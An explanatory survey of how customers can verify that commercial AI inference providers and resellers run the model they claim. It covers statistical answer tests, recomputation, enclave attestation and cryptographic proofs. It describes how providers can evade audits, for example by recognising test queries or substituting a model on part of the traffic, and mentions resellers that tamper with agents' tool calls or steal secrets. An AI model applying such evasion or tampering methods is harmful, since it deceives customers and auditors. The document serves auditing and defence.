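# Verifying AI inference between companies: which systems work, what they cost and how mature they are

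## What it means to verify another company's inference

Inference is running a trained AI model on an input to produce an output. Many companies that build on large language models never run one themselves. They send text to a provider, which runs the model and returns the answer, and they pay for each request. A corporate trust boundary separates the two companies, meaning that neither can inspect or control the other's machines. Verifiable inference is any method that gives a verifier (a customer, a device, an auditor or the public) evidence, beyond the provider's word, of how the provider computed an answer.

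*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving inference cryptographically, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the answer, x is the prompt, W is the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and r is a random seed. A public commitment fixes W in advance, and the server cannot choose r. A customer of an ordinary commercial service sees only x and y and has to trust the provider about the rest.

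### One request, three companies

Suppose a firm wants a summary of a supplier's contract. Its application sends the contract and an instruction to a reseller and asks for Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta publishes. The reseller forwards the request to one of several outside hosts that run the model. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers like this reseller to manage API keys, cut costs, fall back on another model when one fails and reach different suppliers through one interface.

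OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the documentation of one such reseller, shows how much happens out of the customer's sight. By default, the reseller compares hosts on measured price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, with better hosts more likely to be chosen. If that host fails, another takes over. The default pool includes hosts that store prompts and may train on them. Hosts can also receive requests with settings they don't support and ignore those settings. Customers can filter hosts by quantisation, the storing of weights in fewer bits, but one of the filter values is "unknown". Customers can tighten these defaults, but OpenRouter describes its labels for hosts' data policies as its best knowledge rather than a definitive source. The customer cannot tell from the answer whether the host followed its stated data policy.

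Encryption protects the text between customer and reseller, and between reseller and host. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that the reseller decrypts the request in between, so it can read and change whatever passes through.

The host's software splits the text into tokens, the word fragments a model works with, often after adding a hidden system prompt at the start. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens at once and stores intermediate results for later use. It then generates the summary one token at a time. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. This is called sampling, and the seed determines the result of the draw. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token. The host runs many customers' requests together in a batch to keep its chips busy. Memory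 is the other large expense. Seventy billion weights take up about 140 GB at 16 bits each and about 35 GB at 4 bits, so heavier quantisation lets the host use fewer chips but slightly changes the outputs.

Running the same request twice can produce different text even when the provider is honest. The chips round at every step, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Solberg notes that results change with the low-level chip program, the shape of the batch and the order of summation, and that one different token changes every token after it. A customer who reruns a request and gets a different text therefore learns very little from the mismatch.

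### How a provider can deviate

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proofs about commercial model services, lists seven ways a provider that holds the right model can still save money on a request. These are the first seven items below. The last three concern tampering in transit and theft.

1. Another model answers: a smaller or older one, or one trained to imitate the original, either always or only when the servers are busy. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial resellers. At one of them their classifier recognised only 13% of the answers sold as GPT-5, against 97% from the official service.
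2. The host quantises more heavily than it advertises, in the weights or in the stored results of prefill.
3. The host skips part of the model. It can drop layers, or use fewer "experts", the sub-networks among which some models choose for each token.
4. The context shrinks. Lin and colleagues speak of silent truncation when a reseller drops part of the conversation or the response because of a hidden limit of its own and gives no sign of it.
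5. The hidden configuration changes: a different system prompt, say, or a smaller allowance for reasoning before the answer.
6. The host abuses speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. Without the check, the customer is buying the small model's text.
7. The customer receives a stored answer to an identical or merely similar earlier request.
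8. Somebody on the route rewrites the answer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious resellers in the wild that could tamper with tool calls (the commands an AI agent passes to other software) or steal secrets.
9. A company on the route keeps the prompt, or leaks it.
10. The host, or an intruder, copies the weights. This matters where the weights are closed, so that only the developer and its chosen hosts hold them, as when Microsoft's Azure cloud serves OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

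Customers also have difficulty verifying the token counts they are billed for. Wu and colleagues studied 20 resellers and found five that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The extra tokens could come from a long hidden prompt or from altered accounting, and the customer cannot tell which.

An endpoint's answers can differ from those of the official service without any cheating. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints run by resellers that do not document where their answers come from. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers with the response patterns of known models. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of substitution only where the answers match another specific model. A drop in accuracy shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official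 service, but not why. Wu and colleagues add that format conversion, caching and a switch to a backup the customer has accepted can all be part of normal service. Verification tools are therefore useful only once the verifier has a precise claim to test.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Most of the deviations above break integrity, which requires that the answer come unaltered from the stated model. Retaining a prompt or stealing the weights breaks confidentiality, which requires that only the agreed software can read the prompt, the answer or the weights. Evidence for either property does not establish the other.

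A reseller can forward every request faithfully and keep a copy of each. Comparing answers cannot reveal the copying because the answers are unaffected, a limit Wu and colleagues concede in their own method. A cryptographic proof of the computation doesn't protect the prompts either, because the provider needs them in readable form to run the model and build the proof. Song's threat model therefore assumes the provider has all user data. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the computation was correct, hides the provider's secrets from the verifier, but the provider can still see the customer's data.

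A trusted execution environment (TEE, or enclave) is a hardware-protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or alter. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how an outsider can check what runs inside one. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes, and the accumulated record of hashes is called the measurement. The hardware then signs the measurement with a private key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer fused into the chip. Only the holder of the private key can produce this digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signed report is called the attestation. The customer's software follows the attestation's certificates up to the chip vendor's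 own key, the root of trust, which it has to accept without further proof.

All this identifies the software, but not necessarily the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside TEEs, explains in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* that the hardware measures the machine at launch, before the server loads the weights from disk. An enclave could therefore keep the supplier's contract private from all outsiders and still summarise it with 4-bit weights.

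Tinfoil's remedy is a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the provider to fixed weights. Its software splits the weight files into 4 KB blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes together in a Merkle tree until a single 32-byte root remains. The root goes into the start-up settings that the hardware measures. When the server later reads the weights, the operating system checks each block against the root and returns an error on any mismatch. With open weights, anyone can recompute the root from the public files. With closed weights, customers can use the root to check that the model hasn't changed, but not to find out what the model is. To address this, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes benchmarking the secret weights on attested hardware and issuing a certificate that ties the scores to the hash an open-source server reports when it loads the weights.

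A commitment to weights doesn't prove that a particular answer came from them. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave signs a hash of the system prompt, input, measured weights and output, along with a fresh number that stops anyone from replaying an old statement. If a design leaves the system prompt out of that hash, a provider can change the prompt and every check will still pass.

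In one respect, confidentiality does depend on integrity. If the code inside an enclave sends data to another server, the data is exposed even though the hardware worked perfectly, so Gloria Z argues that there is no privacy without knowing which code runs. An attestation only identifies the code, so somebody still has to read it to check that it keeps the data private.

### Four kinds of evidence

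A verifier can examine the answers alone, repeat the computation, rely on attested hardware or check a cryptographic proof. Solberg divides the field in nearly the same way.

Tests on answers require the least from the provider, which does not have to cooperate or even know that it is being tested. The verifier needs an account and a trusted reference to compare the answers with, either the developer's own service or a copy of open weights. It must also assume that the provider does not recognise the test questions and treat them better than ordinary traffic, which is a weak assumption. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examined such methods under adversarial conditions and found that statistical tests on text need many queries and fail against subtle substitutions.

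Recomputation means running the request again and comparing the results. The verifier needs the weights, the whole prompt including its hidden part, and the sampling seed. Song objects that the customer of a closed model never has these. The same objection applies to methods in which the provider sends fingerprints of the model's internal values. If the weights are open, the verifier doesn't have to trust anyone, but it must pay for a second run and allow for the rounding differences described earlier, which *DiFR* (2025) focuses on. A verifier without the hardware can delegate the rerun to others, but then it relies on at least one of them being honest.

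For attested hardware, the verifier has the chip vendor's public keys and a list of approved measurements. Ideally it also has the source code and a transparency log, a public append-only record of approved software that makes later changes visible. It must still trust the vendor's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through such things as timing or memory access. The verifier depends heavily on the vendor because, as Gloria Z notes, anyone who can certify keys in the vendor's name could produce valid attestations for any software without owning a chip. However, this is the only one of the four approaches that addresses confidentiality, and designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil are already in production.

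A cryptographic proof requires the least trust. The verifier holds the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof, and relies on mathematical assumptions and a correct checking program. Soundness means that the verifier will accept a false claim only with a stated, tiny probability. Some proofs are also short and need no exchange of messages between the two sides; zero-knowledge proofs of this type are called zkSNARKs. If the weights are closed, however, someone has to vouch that the commitment matches the advertised model. Proofs also use exact integers, while chips round their results, so a provider must either serve an integer version of its model or prove that the rounding stayed within bounds.

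*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties a request to its answer. The paper states that the signature proves neither which weights ran nor that no hidden prompt exists, so signed receipts do not seem to be a fifth kind of verification. When the provider signs, the receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion, as Song remarks. Receipts are more useful for checking intermediaries. A host's signature would show the firm with the contract that the reseller had not altered the summary.

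### What a large platform would ask

A platform that wants to send its users' requests to another company's model has to choose among verification systems whose guarantees barely overlap. Asking the same seven questions about each system makes them comparable.

1. What exactly does the evidence show? It can concern the software at launch, the weights in use, one particular answer, or merely a resemblance between two sets of answers.
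2. Who remains trusted? The list should cover every company on the route. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), for instance, proposes putting the reseller's forwarding software inside an enclave, because a well-protected host is little help if the reseller reads everything first.
3. Does the system support closed weights and normal serving? Song asks that a proof reveal neither the weights nor the hidden prompts and that the provider's engine run unchanged, with batching, random sampling and caching. Long contexts are a separate test, since the work of attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the length.
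4. What does it cost, and compared with what? Tinfoil's weight check makes the first loading of a model from a fast disk about 80% slower and adds nothing once the weights are in the GPU's memory. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A bare percentage or multiple hides the fact that one is paid at start-up and the other on every request.
5. What volume does it carry? Solberg's prover needs 92.5 seconds on one GPU for a 4,096-token sequence through a model with 32 billion weights. That is about 39 requests an hour.
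6. Who has audited it, and what did they find? When the security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's design, Gloria Z reports, it put heavy emphasis on gaps in the measurement. Feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments that the hardware does not measure can change how the software behaves while the attestation stays valid.
7. What happens when a check fails? A client can verify an attestation before it sends the prompt, and withhold the prompt if the check fails. In Song's design the proof arrives after the answer, so the user may already have acted on a bad one. Honest failures count as well, because a platform with a billion requests a day would see about a thousand of them even at Song's target of roughly one in a million.

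### Five levels of maturity

A system's maturity is separate from the strength of its guarantee. Maturity can also vary within a single product, whose software attestation may be in daily use while its per-answer evidence is still at the research stage.

1. Paper: a published design or security argument, with no working implementation of the whole.
2. Working prototype: code that runs on real models and yields measurements, in the hands of its developers or of researchers. Solberg's and Song's provers are here.
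3. Limited customer trial: selected outside customers send real requests, usually under special terms, and the provider can still change or withdraw the system.
4. General availability: any eligible customer can buy the service and run its checks, with documentation and support.
5. Large-scale service under outside scrutiny: the system carries the everyday traffic of a major product while independent researchers can inspect the software, attack it and publish what they find.

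## Testing a provider from its answers alone

A customer can test a provider without its help by sending it questions and studying the replies. Because even an honest provider's answers vary, the usual approach is to compare many replies from the endpoint with many from a trusted reference, which for a closed model is the developer's own service. These tests therefore work better for checking resellers and outside hosts than for checking developers. A customer who buys a closed model directly from its developer can only compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not which model was originally running.

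### Comparing two samples

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a formal statistical test. They took 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue. They then drew about ten continuations per prompt, up to 50 tokens long, from the endpoint and as many from the reference, which makes roughly 250 answers on each side. The similarity of two continuations of the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test computes

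D = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).

If both samples come from the same model with the same settings, answers agree across the samples about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. If the models differ, answers agree less often across the samples, and D is larger. Statisticians call D the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.

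The tester also needs to know how large D can get by chance. One way to find out is to shuffle the two samples together, split them at random and recompute D, many times. If the real D is larger than 95% of these values, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two sides are equal. An honest endpoint will fail this test one time in twenty, so a customer who tests an honest provider every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

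Counting matching positions is crude, and two different models could in principle produce a D of zero. It still worked better than stricter measures such as counting identical answers, because a small sample of long texts may contain no two identical answers. Gao and colleagues measured a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five open models. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Many services return text without the underlying tokens, so the test has to compare characters, which is harder. It still detected every swap between models of different families. Serving Llama 3.1 8B in place of Llama 3.1 70B would save a host a great deal of money, but the test distinguished the two only 75% of the time.

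In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial Llama endpoints at nine companies, and 11 endpoints failed. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. However, its answers were also less varied than the reference's, which a changed sampling setting could cause without any change of model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints passed. The paper discloses this interest. The results do not describe what the nine companies sell today.

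### Substitutions that escape

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), examines how well such tests work when the provider is trying to pass them, covering six techniques.

| Technique | What it can detect | How a provider escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the style of the text | Different models, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work | Serve an 8-bit version of the right model: accuracy drops to about 50%, a coin toss |
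| Ask the model what it is | Often the model family, rarely the size or quantisation | Add a hidden system prompt that gives another name |
| Two-sample test (MMD) | 8-bit versions of larger models, some of the time | Substitute only part of the traffic |
| Benchmarks | Large losses of ability | Quantise, recognise the benchmark questions, or keep the sampling settings secret |
| Match greedy output word for word | Nothing reliable, since no service matched a local copy exactly | No effort needed |
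| Compare token probabilities | Quantisation and small version changes | Stop returning the probabilities |

Quantisation is the hardest substitution to detect from text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. The two-sample test detected 8-bit versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when the provider used them for every request. Gao and colleagues had detected 8-bit weights much more often with nearly the same test and the same kind of prompt, so the detection rate seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

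A provider can weaken the test further by randomly sending some requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the real one. The more requests go to the real model, the closer the overall distribution of answers is to that model's. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit model, the test rejected the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

A more selective provider can look for signs of an audit, such as well-known benchmark questions or repeated prompts, and send only those requests to the real model. No sample is large enough to catch this, because every answer in the sample comes from the real model.

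### Token probabilities and chosen questions

Some services return, with each token, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Cai and colleagues judged these log-probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, but still not accurate enough, because the values vary slightly with the chips and serving software. The customer also needs a reference copy to compare them with. Four of the eleven services they surveyed in March 2025, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, returned no log-probabilities. A related method by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR*, needs only text from the provider but still requires the customer to run the model's weights.

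The other improvement is to choose better questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, for example of letters, numbers or colours. Models strongly favour some options, different models favour different ones, and each answer uses very few tokens. The auditor first asks the official service each question 1,000 times and stores the frequencies. An audit then asks the suspect endpoint each question 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test gives the probability that a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance. The method combines the five probabilities so that one question with a very large gap can decide the result, which helps if the provider has recognised some of the others.

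They tried this on 16 current models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models they studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Its 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Every substitution used a different model, so the result does not apply to a host that serves a quantised version of the right model.

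The method is also sensitive to changes in configuration. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed up to 31% of audits when the endpoint served the right model but added a neutral system prompt or shortened the output limit. Asking for answers in a particular format or style made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of audits. Many resellers add their own system prompt, so an audit may fail for that reason alone.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) presents a test of whether a provider delivers the amount of reasoning effort a customer has bought. The test needs no reference endpoint.

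### How many queries it takes to detect one substitution in ten

Suppose that one of the chosen questions asks for a number from one to ten. The official model answers 7 in 80% of cases, and the cheap substitute does so in 20%. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

A provider that substitutes another model on every request is easy to detect. The customer asks the question four times and raises an alarm if the answer is 7 at most once. An honest provider would set off the alarm 2.7% of the time, and the dishonest one 82%.

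Now let the provider substitute a random tenth of its requests. The share of sevens becomes

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74.

The customer needs about 300 queries to tell 74% from 80%, so four are far too few. With 300 queries, the honest provider returns 240 sevens on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 7. The dishonest one returns 222 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.6. If the customer flags any provider that returns 228 sevens or fewer, they will flag the honest one about 5% of the time and the dishonest one about 80% of the time. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so cutting the substituted share to a tenth requires roughly a hundred times as many.

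Long before that, after only 22 queries, there is a 90% chance that at least one answer came from the cheap substitute. But the customer cannot tell which one, because the real model also gives answers other than 7.

Quantisation takes many more queries to detect. If the quantised version answers 7 in 75% of cases, substituting it for a tenth of the traffic lowers the share from 80% to 79.5%, and the same calculation gives about 40,000 queries. At the prices Miao and colleagues report, these would still cost only 50 cents to 8 dollars. But the customer would have to know the official model's share to within a fraction of a percentage point, and the test would flag an honest host whose settings moved the share by half a point. Asking one question 40,000 times is also conspicuous, and the calculation assumes that the provider picks the requests to substitute at random.

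By asking several questions, the auditor can estimate the share of requests answered by a substitute model. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 2,500 requests were enough to bring the typical error below two percentage points. The method requires that the auditor already have the substitute's answer frequencies and that the provider keep the share constant across questions.

### What audits of resellers have found

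Zhang and colleagues also ran the two-sample test on the unofficial resellers' endpoints that they fingerprinted (see the previous section). They measured both methods' error rates on six endpoints they built themselves, three honest and three that served a different model. The fingerprint test missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, compared with 18.7% and 4.7% for the two-sample test. These error rates are for the easy case, in which a dishonest endpoint substitutes the model on every request.

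The evidence from the commercial endpoints sometimes conflicted. The fingerprint test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, and the two-sample test found no difference on competition mathematics. But accuracy on questions from a medical licensing exam fell from 83.8% at Google's own service to about 37% at each reseller. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

A substitute model can also score close to the real one on some benchmarks. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" had the response patterns of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 42.9%, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o mini. On competition mathematics it scored 3.3%, against 14.4%. A customer who had checked only the science questions would probably not have noticed the difference.

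Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that used 17 such services, four of which had since closed. Those papers may report results from a different model than the one they name, and nobody can now test the services that have closed.

### Moonshot AI's verifier for Kimi

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies sell access to them. After complaints that Kimi K2 handled tool calls badly at some of these vendors, Moonshot built a public test called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends each vendor the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service.

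The test's first measure is whether the vendor's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. The F1 score for this is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the vendor's calls that the official service also made) and recall (the share of the official calls that the vendor also made). The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose contents fit the format the receiving software requires. Selected results for Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025 show how far vendors differed.

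| Endpoint | Tool calls made | Schema accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM (open-source serving software) | 1,325 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Repeated runs of the official service also vary. Their F1 averaged 84% and went as low as 82.7%, so Moonshot AI accepts any score above 80%. Nebius scored well below that and made about half as many tool calls as the official service.

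The vLLM row is the most useful for interpreting the others. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to run models, and anyone can load the published Kimi weights into it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor did this and at first got only 218 valid tool calls, while the official service produced more than 1,200. The weights were correct, but vLLM was leaving out the marker that signals the start of the model's reply, garbling empty messages in the conversation history, and discarding valid calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual form. After Moonshot AI corrected the prompt template, the count rose to 1,007.

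Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot AI's own service has a component that prevents the model from generating such calls, but vLLM had no such component at the time. A host running the genuine weights on standard software would therefore have scored about 76%, close to Together's 72%. Low schema accuracy in this test is weak evidence of substitution.

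The reseller OpenRouter reached a similar view from its own traffic. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, writes that OpenRouter does not believe any of its hosts ever degraded a model on purpose. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in good relations with its hosts, but it also has unusually good data. It checks that every tool call is validly formatted, names a tool that was offered and supplies arguments that match that tool. These calls come from customers' real requests, so a host cannot prepare for them as it could for a benchmark. In October 2025 OpenRouter began offering customers the option of using hosts with better tool-calling records. According to its *Exacto Variant*, it now ranks hosts this way automatically for requests that involve tools. This improves the quality customers get but does not establish which model a host runs.

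Moonshot AI has since widened its test. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, traces many of the earlier complaints to wrong sampling settings. The new version first checks that a vendor enforces the right settings, then tests image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The company also promised a public leaderboard and early access to new models, so that vendors could find faults before customers did. vLLM (2026) reported that selected partners were validating their deployments in July 2026, before the release of Kimi K3's weights.

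This is probably the best example of one company routinely testing others' inference, and it works because most vendors want to pass honestly. Moonshot AI publishes half of the tool-call questions, so a dishonest vendor could recognise those and route them to a faithful copy of the model. Moonshot also competes with the vendors it grades.

### Individual answers and customers' data

A passed test covers only the questions the customer asked, on the days of the test. The summary of the supplier's contract in the earlier example may still have come from a substitute an hour later. A failed test doesn't show which answers are bad. Even if a customer could establish that a host uses a substitute for exactly one request in ten, each answer would still have a 90% chance of being genuine, and the customer couldn't tell which ones to throw away or refuse to pay for.

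Nor can any number of queries show who read the data, since storing or reading a prompt leaves the answer unchanged.

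## Rerunning the computation when the weights are public

A customer who has a copy of the model can check a particular answer by rerunning the request, which isn't possible by comparing samples. Rounding makes results differ even when the provider is honest, so the customer has to know how large a difference rounding can cause.

### Why honest runs differ

The order of addition can change the result because a chip keeps only a fixed number of digits. The 16-bit format bf16, which many hosts use, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the two ones are added together first, the total is 258. Chips usually keep more digits while computing a long sum, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

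A model's matrix multiplications add up thousands of products at a time, and a GPU divides this work among many small processors. How it divides the work depends on the kernel (the low-level program for the operation), and the choice of kernel depends partly on how many requests share the batch. In mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can even affect which experts handle a token. The type of GPU, its software libraries and the number of GPUs that share the model also affect the computation.

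Most of these discrepancies are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the two texts then diverge. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to the same software running a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. He got 80 different answers, even with greedy decoding.

A verifier can avoid this divergence by appending the provider's answer to the prompt and running the whole sequence through the model in a single prefill, instead of generating its own text. At every position, the model predicts the next token from the provider's text so far, so a near-tie between two tokens no longer invalidates the comparison at later positions.

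Prefill handles all positions in parallel, so checking an answer is also cheaper than generating it. *DiFR* puts the throughput of checking at three to five times that of generation, while *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a check at about 1% of the cost of the original generation. The 1% figure is probably based on a server that generates one answer at a time and leaves most of its chip idle. Commercial hosts batch many requests, so a factor of three to five seems more realistic for them. The saving also shrinks when the prompt is long and the answer short, as with the contract summary, because most of the host's own work is then prefill.

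### Making every run identical

One remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. Horace He showed that they remove much of the variation as long as the model, software and GPU type stay the same. A verifier with the provider's exact set-up then only has to test whether two results are equal. Customers who compare several hosts rarely have each host's exact set-up, since every host has its own GPUs and modified software.

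*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library designed to produce identical bits on different GPUs. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, which builds a network for renting out computing power for AI. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps computes different entries in parallel, in any order, but adds the terms of each entry strictly in sequence. It also replaces functions such as the exponential with versions that give the same result everywhere.

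RepOps is slower because it gives up some parallelism. Large matrix multiplications took about 35% longer than with Nvidia's own kernels on a T4 GPU, and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. Inference with the whole Llama 3.1 8B model took 98% longer on an A100. A Llama model with a billion weights took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on the T4, which has less memory. The baseline in each case is ordinary PyTorch on the same GPU at 32-bit precision. Commercial hosts use 16 bits or fewer, so the slowdown relative to a normal service is larger than these percentages. RepOps also ran on only one GPU at a time, and the largest in these tests had 80 GB of memory, too little to hold the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, which take up 280 GB at 32 bits.

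Gensyn has since packaged reproducible inference as a tool for developers. Its *Introducing REE* describes a Reproducible Execution Environment in which the same model and inputs give the same output on all supported hardware. Each run also produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, prompt and configuration, so anyone with the weights can repeat the run and compare the results. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey posted on GitHub, describes a similar service called EigenAI, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format and returns a signed receipt that others can use to replay them.

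### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the model's internal values

Other methods accept small differences and measure them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the company Prime Intellect, has the provider send a fingerprint of the model's activations (its intermediate values) with the answer.

1. Just before it chooses a token, the model has computed a final list of activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Once every 32 tokens, and once for the prompt, the provider's software picks out the 128 largest by magnitude.
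2. Storing each value and its position would take 6 bytes. Instead, the software divides the positions by a number m and keeps the remainders, having chosen m so that all 128 remainders differ. It then finds the polynomial of degree 127 or less that passes through all 128 points in modular arithmetic. The coefficients take 2 bytes each, and the whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The full list of activations would take 8,192 bytes per token.
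3. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in one prefill and finds its own 128 largest values.
4. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions and compares the values. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects it if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

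The method relies on large activations because rounding mostly disturbs small ones. When Ong and colleagues computed the same activations twice for 2,000 prompts, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096. The next table shows how much honest and altered runs differed.

| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
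|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the attention software | at most 28 |
| A hidden system prompt | at least 67 |
| The model | at least 125 |

The hidden prompt that came closest to passing was a short instruction to praise tacos. Every honest run passed and every altered one failed, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after studying these same error statistics. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because each pairing of GPUs produced only about 20,000 fingerprints. Zero failures among 20,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 7,000, far above Song's target for honest failures.

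For a model with 13 billion weights, producing the fingerprint took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds. The method is weakest at detecting quantisation. It distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit computation when the verifier used 32 bits, but Ong and colleagues concede that the margin between 8 and 16 bits is small. They also warn that a customer could search for prompts that magnify rounding errors, causing an honest provider to fail the check.

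The more serious gap is that the fingerprint shows how the large model processes a text, but not which model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the answer, run it once through the large model in a cheap prefill, and send a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* calls such a fingerprint a proof of reconstructability rather than of authentic generation.

Prime Intellect has used TOPLOC outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model on answers generated by computers (nodes) it did not control. Verifiers could check randomly selected batches up to 100 times faster than the nodes had generated them. The system rewarded valid work and penalized invalid work. Nodes do not know which batches will be checked, so if the verifier checks one in 20, a node that cheats must stand to lose more than 20 times what it saves, or cheating will be profitable.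 The project added separate checks on sampling, which TOPLOC's fingerprint does not cover.

### DiFR: the same random draw

*DiFR* checks the choice of tokens itself. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The serving software vLLM then adds a separate random number, multiplied by the temperature (the setting for how varied the answers are), to each logit and outputs the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so if a verifier uses the same seed, model and settings, only rounding can make it choose a different token.

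For each position, the verifier computes

δ = (highest total) − (total of the token the provider returned).

If both sides chose the same token, δ is zero. Suppose the verifier's totals in the contract summary are 5.30 for "supplier" and 5.25 for "vendor", and the provider returned "vendor". Then δ is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If the provider had returned a word with a total of 2.30, δ would be 3, and rounding almost never produces a gap that large. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs.

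More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, but often more than 95% still match when it deviates slightly, so detecting a deviation takes many tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with honest runs on different types of GPU. A score of 1 means the test separates honest from deviating batches perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The scores cover only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

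| Deviation | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of prefill results | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A 300-token summary would thus be nearly long enough to show that the host had used 4-bit weights to generate it. Detecting subtler deviations requires evidence from many answers, and a batch of 10,000 tokens does not show which answer was bad. On this model, averaging completely hides the change in temperature, although the test did detect it when the verifier and provider had identical GPUs and software.

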